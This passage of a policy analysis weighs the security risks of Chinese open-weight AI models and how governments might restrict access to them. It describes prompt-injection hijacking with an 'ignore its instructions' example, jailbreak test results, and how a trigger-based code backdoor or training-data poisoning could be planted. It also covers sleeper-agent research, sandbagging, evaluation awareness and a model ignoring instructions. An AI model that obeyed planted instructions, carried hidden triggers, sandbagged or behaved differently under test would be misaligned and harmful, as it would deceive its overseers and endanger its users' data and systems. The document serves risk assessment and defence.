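A user who jailbreaks a model persuades it to do something it would normally refuse, such as help with malware. In a hijacking, the user is innocent and a third party hides instructions in something the model reads. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, lists emails, websites and code repositories as places where attackers can hide these instructions. For example, a guest might write to a travel company's assistant and ask it to ignore its instructions and send the last ten bookings. A weak model with access to the records might do it.

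Hijacking matters more to a buyer than jailbreaking because it endangers the company that runs the model. A jailbroken model mostly endangers outsiders, and a criminal who wants one can download a copy whatever American companies do.

CAISI has run the most systematic comparisons, and in September 2025 it tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.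 TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* noted that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using DeepSeek's service. An American company that downloads those weights therefore gets the same weaknesses.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI is part of his department, but some of its later findings reflect well on a Chinese model, which makes it less likely that it slanted these results to suit him.

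CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found that model much harder to hijack. CAISI hid attacks in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office. For each combination of malicious task and hiding place, it used the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

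GLM-5.2 did less well on tests of misuse. It refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did.

CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, as they are for ordinary customers, but added none to the Chinese models because a company that downloads the weights gets none. This is the right comparison for a buyer choosing between Claude and a copy of GLM-5.2 without filters, though a buyer can also add its own. The comparison is a poor guide to whether Z.ai trains its models less carefully than Anthropic does, because some of the difference comes from the filters.

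Weak refusals sometimes even help the user, as Hugging Face found when it used GLM 5.2 to investigate its break-in.

Refusals matter more as the models get better at hacking. When CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 in July, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. The closed American models tested for comparison had their system-level safeguards off, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, so we can't tell from this test how often they would refuse in normal use.

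In October, the security research firm Irregular found that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. This is more worrying for a company that wants to use the model, because an agent with access to the company's files has to stop when told to.

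### Political slant

CAISI measures political slant by asking models questions about China and counting how many Chinese Communist Party talking points their answers agree with. In its DeepSeek evaluation, the Chinese models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading party narratives as the American ones. iHLS, a security news site, reported that there were 190 questions and that DeepSeek's answers were consistent across English and Chinese.

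Kimi K2 Thinking behaved differently when CAISI tested it in November 2025 with a larger set of questions. It agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American company that tested Kimi only in English would have missed most of the slant its Chinese-speaking customers would see.

Censorship can also make a model look safer than it is. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether 19 Chinese and Western models would help with influence campaigns, and the Chinese models generally complied less than most Western ones. The researchers also tested 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen Square protests. Because these claims are true, a model that refuses to help with them is avoiding the subject. For ten of the 19 models, compliance was less than 10 percentage points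 lower on these claims than on other political topics. But the researchers concluded that censorship explained part of the apparent caution in models from two Chinese laboratories.

A slant like this matters a good deal in a product that summarises news, teaches history or helps an analyst write about Taiwan, but hardly at all in an assistant that handles refunds. Running the model on American servers does not remove the slant.

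### Insecure code and sensitive words

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike looked for a less obvious effect of political training. It gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, each with 121 different descriptions of the customer that had no bearing on the task. One prompt might ask for code for a financial institution, and another for the same code for a financial institution based in Tibet. CrowdStrike sent each prompt five times, for 30,250 prompts in all, and used another AI model to grade the code. The grader identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on a sample of 85 replies that a person had also scored.

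R1's programs were vulnerable 19% of the time when the prompt had no added description, and 27.2% of the time when it said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike's summary calls this an increase of "up to 50%", which is relative to the original rate; the rise was about 8 percentage points. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that Beijing bans, also led to significantly less secure code.

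The Tibet figure is weak evidence on its own, because the increase amounts to about 20 extra vulnerable programs out of 250, and a few of the 121 descriptions would probably stand out by chance. The pattern is better evidence, because the words that made a difference were ones that the Chinese government objects to. CrowdStrike also gave R1 a larger job, building a website for a Uyghur community group. The site worked, but R1 left all of it open to anyone, including the page for managing users' accounts. A site for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

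CrowdStrike gave the same prompts to several Western models, including two open ones that it did not name. Lawfare put the rate for one of them at 16% without added descriptions, close to R1's 19%. CrowdStrike did not publish figures for how much the sensitive words changed the Western models' code, so it is hard to judge how unusual R1's increase was. The clearest contrast was that R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it.

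*CIPHER* (2026) tested seven models on the same cryptographic programming tasks, with 150 prompts in each of three versions: one that nudged the model towards insecure code, a neutral one, and one that asked for secure code. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an American model, did worst, with at least one vulnerability in 89.1% of its replies. Alibaba's small Qwen2.5 Coder 7B did best, at 56.0%. This doesn't prove that Qwen writes safer code, because a bigger model may write longer programs with more places to go wrong. But the gap of 33 percentage points is about four times the increase that CrowdStrike found for Tibet. Across all seven models, asking for secure code reduced the rate only slightly, from 74.2% with the neutral prompt to 71.7%. Anyone who puts AI-written code into a product therefore has to check it, whichever country the model comes from.

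### How a planted behaviour would work

A developer could plant a hidden behaviour by training a model on two kinds of example. In most, the model gets an ordinary request and writes good code. In a few, the request contains a trigger, perhaps an odd phrase or the name of a particular company, and the model writes code with a flaw the developer knows how to exploit. The trained model then passes every test that doesn't include the trigger.

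An attacker in China could set off a backdoor without connecting to the model, by putting the trigger phrase in an invoice or a support message that the model will read. On an isolated network, the trigger could be something that turns up naturally, such as a date or the word "Navy". The damage depends on what the model is allowed to do. A model that only summarises documents can write a bad summary, while one that writes software can put a flaw into a product that runs outside the isolated network.

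Outsiders, as well as developers, could plant a backdoor in a model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 planted documents in the training data were enough to make models of several sizes produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. American developers also train on text from the open web, where anyone can post documents.

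A third party could also edit finished weights and upload the result under a familiar name. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested such edits on 18 models with several designs. Comparing the altered weights with a clean reference copy could still reveal the edits. The researchers caution that their results don't prove any design immune or vulnerable in general. A company can reduce this risk by downloading from the original developer and checking that the file matches the published one. This catches third-party tampering but not a behaviour that the developer trained in from the start, because then no clean copy exists.

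### Looking for one

Trying every possible trigger is hopeless. Suppose a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long:

100,000³ = 10^15 possible triggers

At a million tests a second, trying every possible three-token trigger would take about 32 years, and trying every four-token trigger would take 100,000 times as long. Testers therefore have to guess the trigger or look for signs of it inside the model. CrowdStrike guessed, and acknowledged that "to some extent" the political biases it studied "were easy to anticipate and thus prove". A saboteur would choose a trigger that is harder to guess than a politically sensitive topic such as Tibet.

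Retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor from a model. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training, and training against it mostly taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely. Anthropic researchers later found that they could detect when the models were about to misbehave from a simple measurement of their internal activity, but they had built the models themselves and knew what to look for.

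Tests for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, have similar problems. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a contest in which testers tried ten detection methods on a set of models, some of which other researchers had trained to underperform. The testers could not reliably identify the sandbagging models.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that such a model may act less dangerously than it would in real use or hide its risky abilities, which is known as sandbagging. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* raises the same concern about Chinese models but notes that researchers have also seen sandbagging in Western frontier models.

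CrowdStrike's study comes closest to showing a planted behaviour in a released Chinese model. When asked for the Falun Gong code, DeepSeek's R1 would sometimes write a full plan in its reasoning and then reply that it couldn't help. CrowdStrike ran the model with no outside filter, so the refusals are in the weights. To comply with China's 2023 rules on generative AI, DeepSeek probably trained the model to avoid the subject.

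The insecure code looks more like an accident. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write it. It suggested that political training had led the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things generally, and that this affected the code it wrote. That is plausible, because a saboteur would be unlikely to choose a trigger that so few valuable targets use, or an effect so weak that it caused only about one extra vulnerable program in every 12.

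CAISI's tests don't show whether anyone has planted a well-hidden backdoor in a model. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 did not look for inputs that trigger hidden behavior, and a model with such a backdoor would have got the same scores.

### What the House chairs found

The House chairs' fifth finding, in the words of the House Homeland Security Committee, is that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Bot Mutiny describes the main evidence, which is that independent researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. This matches CrowdStrike's result. The chairs also cite the assessments of the hacking ability of Zhipu's newest model, and an estimate that someone could cut its refusals from about 95% of requests to between 3% and 6% for $4,400.

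The code studies support the finding well. An ordinary programming benchmark doesn't mention Tibet, so a company that relied on one would have concluded that R1 was about as safe as its rivals. CrowdStrike also warned companies against relying on such benchmarks and advised them to test a model thoroughly in the setting where they plan to use it. The studies don't justify suspecting only Chinese models. Claude may also have oddities that no benchmark covers, and most researchers have looked for political triggers only where they expected to find them.

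The $4,400 figure concerns a different danger, which is how cheaply a criminal can get an unrestricted hacking tool. That is a reason to worry about anyone releasing powerful weights. It isn't evidence against running the copy on Airbnb's servers, because nobody has removed that copy's refusals. The starting point of 95% even suggests that Zhipu put some effort into them.

The chairs also looked at Chinese military purchasing. According to IANS, a July tender for a People's Liberation Army cyber training centre required DeepSeek, and a second military project specified an offline network running models made by four Chinese companies. Large American companies use some of the same model families. These military requirements make the developers look closer to the Chinese state, but they don't show that the army has tampered with the copies everyone else gets.

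In their broader argument about trust, the chairs write that a company that adopts a model also takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that those people increasingly answer to Beijing. Both points are true, and no test result would refute them. They justify more caution where the Chinese government would gain a lot from a hidden flaw than where it would gain nothing.

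### Can users protect themselves?

A company that holds a model's weights can examine, retrain and isolate the model, but it has to rely on the developer's assurances about Claude or GPT. It also knows that the copy it tested is the one it will run later, whereas the developer of a hosted model can change it at any time.

Inspection has found political slants in some models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a tool that compares two models' internal activity and identifies patterns unique to one of them. In versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, it found a pattern associated with alignment to the Chinese government without being told to look for one. The researchers then strengthened and weakened the pattern in 17 steps and had Claude grade the answers to 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tibet and press freedom. The same method found a pattern for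 American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama. A company could use such a tool to find and reduce a political slant. The tool would help much less against a planted trigger, because a pattern activated only by one rare phrase won't appear unless the test material includes that phrase.

Retraining has a similar record. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. Slant appears in ordinary use, so a developer can collect examples and correct it, but nobody can collect examples of a behaviour that hasn't appeared.

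Isolation protects data and makes it harder for an outsider to deliver a trigger. It doesn't make the model's code or advice any better.

Few companies employ anyone who could examine a model's internals, so being able to inspect an open-weight model gives most of them little advantage over using a closed one unless researchers inspect it and publish the results. Users of Claude can't inspect it, but Anthropic can, and American customers can sue Anthropic if it sells them something it has sabotaged. They would have little hope of successfully suing the developer of a model they downloaded for free.

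### A defence system, a bank and a small software firm

A defence ministry should keep Chinese models out of anything that supports operations, even without proof of sabotage. The Chinese government would gain a great deal from a hidden flaw in an American weapons or planning system, and current methods can't rule one out. Military prompts also often mention Taiwan and the South China Sea, so even an accidental bias like R1's could matter. American models can do the same work at a price a military can easily afford.

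Choosing an American supplier addresses the motive for sabotage, but the model might still escalate too readily, so its judgement would need testing. *Hawkish AI?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, tested DeepSeek on a benchmark of foreign-policy decisions, including how to respond in a crisis. CSIS had already run the benchmark on seven other models, five of them American, and found notable differences in what they recommended.

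For a bank, the risk depends on what the model is used for. Summarising internal documents with Qwen on the bank's own machines adds little risk beyond that of any other model, as long as the machines can't send data out. An agent that reads customers' emails and can also move money is dangerous with any model, because a single successful hijacking could be expensive. CAISI's results favour closed American models for that work, but the bank should still require a person to approve payments. Writing code for the payment system is the hardest case, because skilled reviewers may miss a deliberate flaw and a foreign intelligence service would have a motive to put one there. The saving from a cheaper model is tiny compared with the possible loss, so the bank has good reason to pay for an American one.

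No government has much reason to sabotage a small firm that sells booking software to hotels, and the saving from using a Chinese model may decide whether the firm makes a profit. Its main dangers are hijacking and ordinary bugs. Whichever model it chooses, it can reduce both by limiting what the agent can reach, scanning the code, and having someone read the parts that handle passwords and payments. It should choose the model by version, since R1-0528 was easy to hijack and GLM-5.2 was not. If it hopes to sell to the Pentagon, the pending procurement bans are a better reason to avoid Chinese weights than any of the test results.

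## Can a government block access to a hosted model?

A government can shut off a hosted model quickly, because the provider only has to stop responding to requests. Willison, a programmer whose script was sending Fable a greeting about once a minute, lost access four hours and 38 minutes after Anthropic received the June order (Willison, 2026). Anthropic also asked Amazon to revoke access through its cloud for "all users in all regions", LBC reported, so customers who bought the models there lost access too.

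Anthropic could act that fast because it blocked everyone. To block only Chinese users, a provider has to know who its customers are. For many accounts, it knows little more than an email address, a payment card and the IP address of each request.

### Where to draw the line

A location rule depends on where the user currently is. The provider can check the user's internet address instantly and, for paying customers, compare it with the billing address and the card's country. The rule blocks an American on a business trip to Shanghai, but it doesn't block anyone there whose connection appears to come from elsewhere. Some people in China use ChatGPT and Claude that way, according to RTÉ. A Chinese company's office can also use the model in any country where the provider sells.

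Under a residence rule, access depends on where the user normally lives. An American visiting Shanghai keeps access, and a Shanghai resident on holiday in Paris doesn't gain it. But the provider has to ask for proof of address, which can go out of date. An engineer who moved from Shenzhen to Berlin last month may not yet have anything that shows the new address.

A provider can't enforce a nationality rule by checking passports alone. According to Harvard Law Review, the June order defined foreigners to exclude American citizens and lawful residents but include every organisation incorporated outside the United States. A Chinese citizen with a green card could therefore lawfully use Fable, but a provider that checked only passports would wrongly refuse them. The order barred about 95% of the world's people to stop a small number of military users, yet it would have allowed access to an American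 citizen working for one of those users.

For an ownership rule, the provider can consult company registers, commercial databases and the customer's own statements. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in places such as China. Indirect ownership is harder to judge than it sounds. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company in Hong Kong, which owns 60% of a firm in Singapore:

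0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

The Chinese company has a 36% economic interest in the Singapore firm but can outvote everyone else at both levels of ownership. Anthropic announced that it aims to exclude firms under Chinese control, so the Singapore firm is presumably barred. It is less clear whether a firm would be barred if a Chinese fund held 45% of it and picked its chief executive. Ownership rules also don't stop an employee of a barred company from paying for a personal account.

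The table applies four such rules to the same customers. The location and residence rules bar only mainland China.

| Customer | Location | Residence | Nationality (June order) | Ownership (Anthropic's terms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American visiting Shanghai | Refused | Admitted | Admitted | Not covered |
| Chinese student in Boston on a visa | Admitted | Admitted | Refused | Not covered |
| Canadian in Toronto | Admitted | Admitted | Refused | Not covered |
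| Delaware company with a Chinese parent and American staff | Admitted | Admitted | Admitted | Refused |
| Singapore company with a Chinese parent | Admitted | Admitted | Refused | Refused |

The Delaware company shows that nationality is a poor match for the government's stated concern. If Chinese law can compel a parent company to cooperate with intelligence services, those services could plausibly reach the model through its American subsidiary. The June order left the subsidiary's access in place but cut off Canada.

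### Why Anthropic couldn't check nationality in June

The order took effect immediately. Anthropic described Fable as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and the company had never needed to know its users' citizenship. It could have asked them, but a foreign intelligence officer would have lied, and Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it served someone the order barred.

Checking identity documents would not have solved the problem either. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* pointed out that driving licences in most states don't show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. Anthropic had already begun checking some users' documents, but it accepted driving licences, so even those users might not have proved what the order required.

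Business accounts were harder still, because a company's software sends requests through the API, often with nothing to show which person is behind each one. An American bank might have an employee in New York and a contractor in India working through the same account. Only the bank could have separated its American users from its foreign ones, and it would first have had to find every program that called Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to look for the two models inside coding environments, sales platforms and automated agents, including software that switches to the latest model automatically.

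When the government partly relented on 26 June, it avoided the problem by allowing named institutions to use Mythos, including their foreign staff. Officials can list a hundred institutions by hand, but they can't do that for the general public.

### What it would cost to check everyone

A provider with more time could verify its users. Anthropic does this for a few purposes, as described in its *Identity verification on Claude*. An individual shows a physical government ID to a phone camera and may have to take a live selfie. Someone acting for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. These details don't include the organisation's owners, so Anthropic would have to look them up separately to apply its own ownership rule.

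The identity check usually takes under five minutes, according to the help page text quoted in the forum thread *Claude may require identity verification in some cases*. At five minutes each, 100 million users would spend about 8.3 million hours in total. If each check cost a dollar, the total would be $100 million, which a company that has raised $65 billion in one funding round could pay.

Mistakes would do more damage than the bill. Checks fail because of blurry photos, expired documents and mistyped registration numbers, and users who run out of attempts have to contact Anthropic. Suppose that 10,000 of the 100 million users belong to a barred Chinese group, and that a check catches 90% of them and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else:

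barred users refused: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000

lawful users refused: 99,990,000 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000,000

The check would turn away about 111 lawful users for every barred one. I made up these rates, but the imbalance is hard to avoid when the barred group is tiny. State agencies would be overrepresented among the thousand who got through, since they can afford better false papers than students can.

To identify foreign users, a provider would have to check the identity of American users too. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and checking everyone's ID would link those conversations to legal names. Anthropic says its contractor, Persona, collects and holds the ID images, that Anthropic can look at them when needed, and that it doesn't train models on them. These precautions are sensible, but users still have to trust both companies. Persona drew criticism in 2026 after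 researchers found that it had checked users' biometric data against government watchlists, Gizmodo reported, and the chat service Discord dropped a plan to use it. In October 2025, Discord had disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users through a contractor.

Under a nationality rule, a Chinese dissident in Germany, who has more to lose than most users, would have to upload a Chinese passport and would then be refused access.

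### Foreign staff in American companies

American chipmakers already get licences before showing certain designs to some foreign engineers. A nationality rule for a frontier model would extend beyond people who work with particular technical secrets to anyone whose work software uses the model, including a Canadian accountant in Chicago.

Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which users, business units and countries had access to Fable or Mythos, and whether foreign staff could reach the models indirectly. An employer could then give foreign colleagues a weaker model, which would make them less productive through no fault of their own. It could instead withdraw the better model from the whole team, as Anthropic did for all users worldwide.

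Sorting staff by citizenship status also carries legal risk, because American law limits discrimination on that basis. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over how it checked workers' documents for export compliance. The department said the company had demanded unnecessary papers from lawful permanent residents, whom the export rules don't treat as foreigners.

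Developers would suffer most. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that even a control limited to the weights could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worried the government. Over time, it would also make foreign talent harder to recruit. A laboratory's secrets are more valuable than anything its customers see, so the security case for vetting staff is stronger than the case for vetting customers. But a nationality ban excludes people without assessing them individually, as vetting would.

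### A Singapore company with a Chinese owner

A hypothetical firm in Singapore makes software for shipping companies. A company in Hangzhou owns 60% of it, and its Singaporean founders own the rest. The firm buys access to Claude from a local reseller, which buys from Amazon's cloud. Chinese-owned firms are common in Singapore because it is often their first stop when they expand abroad (Fortune, 2026).

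Each company in the chain sees a different part of the picture.

| Company | What it can readily see | What it should check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its agreement with Amazon and some information about use | Whether its sellers apply its ownership rule |
| Amazon | The reseller's account, and the firm's too if the reseller registers it | Whether the buyer meets Anthropic's terms |
| The reseller | The firm's registration papers, address and payments | Who owns the firm, if Amazon's contract requires it |
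| The firm | Its owners, staff and affiliates | Whether it qualifies, and who uses the account |

Anthropic's rule covers customers who buy through other companies' clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. The reseller is best placed to apply the rule, but it earns money from the sale, and refusing sends the customer to a competitor. A reseller that follows the rule looks up the shareholders, finds the Hangzhou company and declines the order. If the reseller doesn't look, Amazon may see only a Singapore business paying its bills, and Anthropic may see even less.

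The firm would more likely have gained access through a provider that restricts by location. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The Pentagon lists all three parents as companies tied to the Chinese military, but that list doesn't bar American companies from selling to them, so the sales were legal. OpenAI said it had suspended API access for Alibaba-affiliated users in June (OODA Loop, *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups*), so it could evidently identify at least some affiliates.

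Under the June order, the firm would have lost access to Fable because it isn't an American company. A Singapore rival with no Chinese shareholders would have lost access too. The order required Anthropic to get a licence, and neither the reseller nor Amazon could have helped by proving who the customer was.

The US government has its own ownership rule, the Affiliates Rule, which BIS issued in September 2025. It extends the restrictions on listed companies to firms they own at least 50% of. BIS suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as a reprieve for the truce. The rule would matter to the shipping firm only if its Hangzhou owner were on one of the lists.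 Even then it would restrict exports, and it is doubtful that answers from a hosted model are exports.

A model provider that checks location would treat the firm as Singaporean, but BIS would treat it as Chinese if it rented chips instead of paying for access to a hosted model. In May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that a licence requirement for advanced chips depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent company is headquartered, wherever the buyer is.

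### How much gets past the checks

Chinese users get around the limits through intermediaries, false accounts and foreign affiliates. Nobody has a reliable total for this use. American developers have reported tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts in the distillation campaigns, but they can count only the ones they detected. The affiliates in Singapore bought access openly from providers willing to sell to them, so those sales weren't evasion. Published reports don't include the size of the sales.

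Blocking access probably works better against copying a model than against using it for hacking. A developer that wants to distil Claude needs a huge number of answers, and that much traffic leaves patterns in payments, timing and the kinds of questions asked. An intelligence officer who wants help with one intrusion may need only a few hundred prompts, about as many as an ordinary programmer sends in a busy week. Identity checks would have to stop that officer at sign-up, when false papers and a cooperative front company help most. Filters on what a model will do therefore matter more than identity checks for stopping serious misuse.

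Imperfect checks are still useful because a large Chinese company can't easily build a product for millions of people on accounts that may suddenly be closed, and its lawyers may object to trying.

### Does the law cover remote use?

BIS has long told cloud companies that letting foreigners use software remotely isn't an export, provided no controlled technology is transferred. The June order was hard to reconcile with that position, and its withdrawal left unsettled whether remote use can count as an export.

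Rozenshtein considers the weights the easiest thing to control under export law, but a customer of a hosted model never receives them. Control over all remote use, rather than just particular dangerous answers, is the hardest to justify. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to argue that the filters are too weak to stop those answers, so the legal question depends on how well the filters work, which is disputed.

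The department's position on weights has since weakened. Its November rule on rented chips also formally removed the Biden administration's export classification for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS can still send a company an individual letter.

The US government could also use sanctions law to block access. Harvard Law Review noted that the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. But the statute behind them protects "informational materials" from such controls, and a chatbot's answers arguably qualify, as Legion LegalTech argued in its June lawsuit.

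A narrower power may address the government's concern better. Under US rules, Americans can need a licence to support certain foreign activities, including Chinese military intelligence, even when they export no controlled item. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) flags this as a risk for cloud companies. An order based on these rules could have required Anthropic to block users working for Chinese military intelligence without cutting off the accountant in Chicago. Anthropic would still have had to identify those users, but it could have concentrated on suspicious accounts.

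Congress could settle the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, a pending bill that would let BIS regulate remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Freshfields describes remote access under the bill as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location. That could cover a prompt to Claude, but BIS would first have to write rules specifying which items and users are covered.

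The Senate version may be narrower. Its sponsors, Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, described it as covering access "through cloud infrastructure" in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly even for its main purpose of controlling rented chips. Companies usually sell a model's answers as a software service, which a law limited to infrastructure might not cover. The Senate had not voted by 30 July. Freshfields thought the bill might pass as part of the annual defence act. It will lapse with this Congress if it doesn't pass in some form by early January.

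China's draft avoids most of these difficulties because it doesn't cover hosted access to restricted models. Moonshot can therefore sell the shipping firm hosted access to Kimi without asking who owns the firm. Chinese developers don't have to collect a hundred million users' passports, but Beijing can't use this list to cut off an American company's hosted access.

### Know-your-customer duties

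Banks must identify their customers and those customers' owners. The US government has been extending similar requirements to companies that supply computing power, but not yet to companies that sell access to hosted models.

In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify foreign customers who rent computing power and report those who train large AI models. It left office a year later without finalising the rule. The Trump administration has attached similar duties to some chip export licences. Under a BIS rule published in January 2026, an applicant for one of these licences must show that the recipient will screen out unauthorised remote users. The applicant must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including those whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there.

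The November rule on rented chips goes further because it bases a chip supplier's licence requirement on how much computing a data centre provides to Chinese-owned companies. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster advised data centre operators and cloud companies to reassess how they check their customers.

None of these rules requires a developer to identify its model's users. The administration's framework for frontier models might, but officials said they would not publish it. The Singapore firm could therefore face closer scrutiny for renting a thousand chips than for paying to use the best model those chips can run.

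A duty modelled on banking rules would make most sense for models like Mythos, which have few customers and could do great harm if misused. Anthropic already gives Mythos only to selected organisations, so the duty would add little paperwork. For a product like Fable, the government could require ownership checks on large business accounts and resellers, and rely on location checks and the model's own filters for ordinary subscribers. Some Chinese users would still get access, but the provider wouldn't have to check every customer's passport.

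## Can a government block a model that anyone can download?

Nobody can switch off a downloaded model the way Anthropic switched off Fable in June. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to Just Security, and neither Moonshot nor any government can now disable the copies. A ban could still change which models large American companies run, but it would have much less effect on everyone else.

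K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. In a common compressed format, each takes up half a byte:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Moonshot's model fits on an ordinary hard drive, and an office with a one-gigabit connection can download it in a little over three hours. Every copy works as well as Moonshot's own, so destroying 999 of 1,000 copies would achieve little if the owner of the last one shared it again. Many copies are presumably in countries where neither Washington nor Beijing has authority. Nobody can list them all, because people can run open models on any suitable computer and, as Stanford HAI notes, no central source tracks their spread.

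Officials would also struggle to recognise the file. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can identify exact copies. But changing a single weight changes the checksum without noticeably affecting the model, so a filter based on checksums is easy to evade.

Running K3 is much harder than storing it. The weights alone would fill the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Few companies own that many, so most would have to rent them from a cloud company that the government can regulate. A ban could therefore limit use of the largest models somewhat, but it would hardly affect use of a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, which takes up about 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop.

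### Who would obey a ban

As of early December 2026, no US law bars private companies in general from running Chinese model weights. If Washington adopted such a ban, officials would enforce it through a fairly small number of businesses.

| Who gets the order | What they would probably do | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Download sites such as Hugging Face | Remove the official Chinese files | Existing copies, foreign mirrors and renamed versions |
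| American cloud companies | Stop selling Kimi and Qwen as ready-made services | Customers who rent bare chips and load their own model |
| Federal contractors | Certify that what they sell the government contains no listed model | Products sold only to private customers |
| App stores | Remove DeepSeek's app | Its website, and all downloaded weights |
| Large companies | Tell their engineers to switch models | Individuals, many small firms and anyone abroad |

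A cloud company that sells access to Kimi could stop within hours. A company that only rents out chips usually doesn't know which model a customer has loaded. It could inspect customers' files to find out, but banks and hospitals would object strongly.

Tracking payments wouldn't help investigators much either. Airbnb and DoorDash paid no Chinese developer, and IANS noted that spending can therefore be a poor measure of how widely companies use the models.

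Contractors have more to lose than most companies. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and an employee who reports it can receive a share of the money recovered. A contractor that lied about which model it started from would be taking a big risk, because the engineers who built the product would know. The House chairs' plan to bar Chinese models from federal systems and contract work includes a narrow waiver process, according to Bot Mutiny.

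Large companies also keep records of the models they use. DoorDash, for example, could tell Congress how many families of Chinese models it had deployed and how long it would take to replace them. A five-person start-up may not have such a list or a lawyer who would ask for one.

Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, suggested that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. That is right if the aim is to keep Kimi away from hackers, since criminals and foreign intelligence services would ignore the ban. But if the aim is to make the American economy less dependent on Chinese models, a ban would mostly succeed if the 500 largest companies obeyed it, even if a million hobbyists did not.

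### How Kimi became Composer

A ban on Chinese models would have to cover American products built on them, or companies could avoid it by retraining and renaming a model. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, has shown how easily customers can miss that a product is built on a Chinese model.

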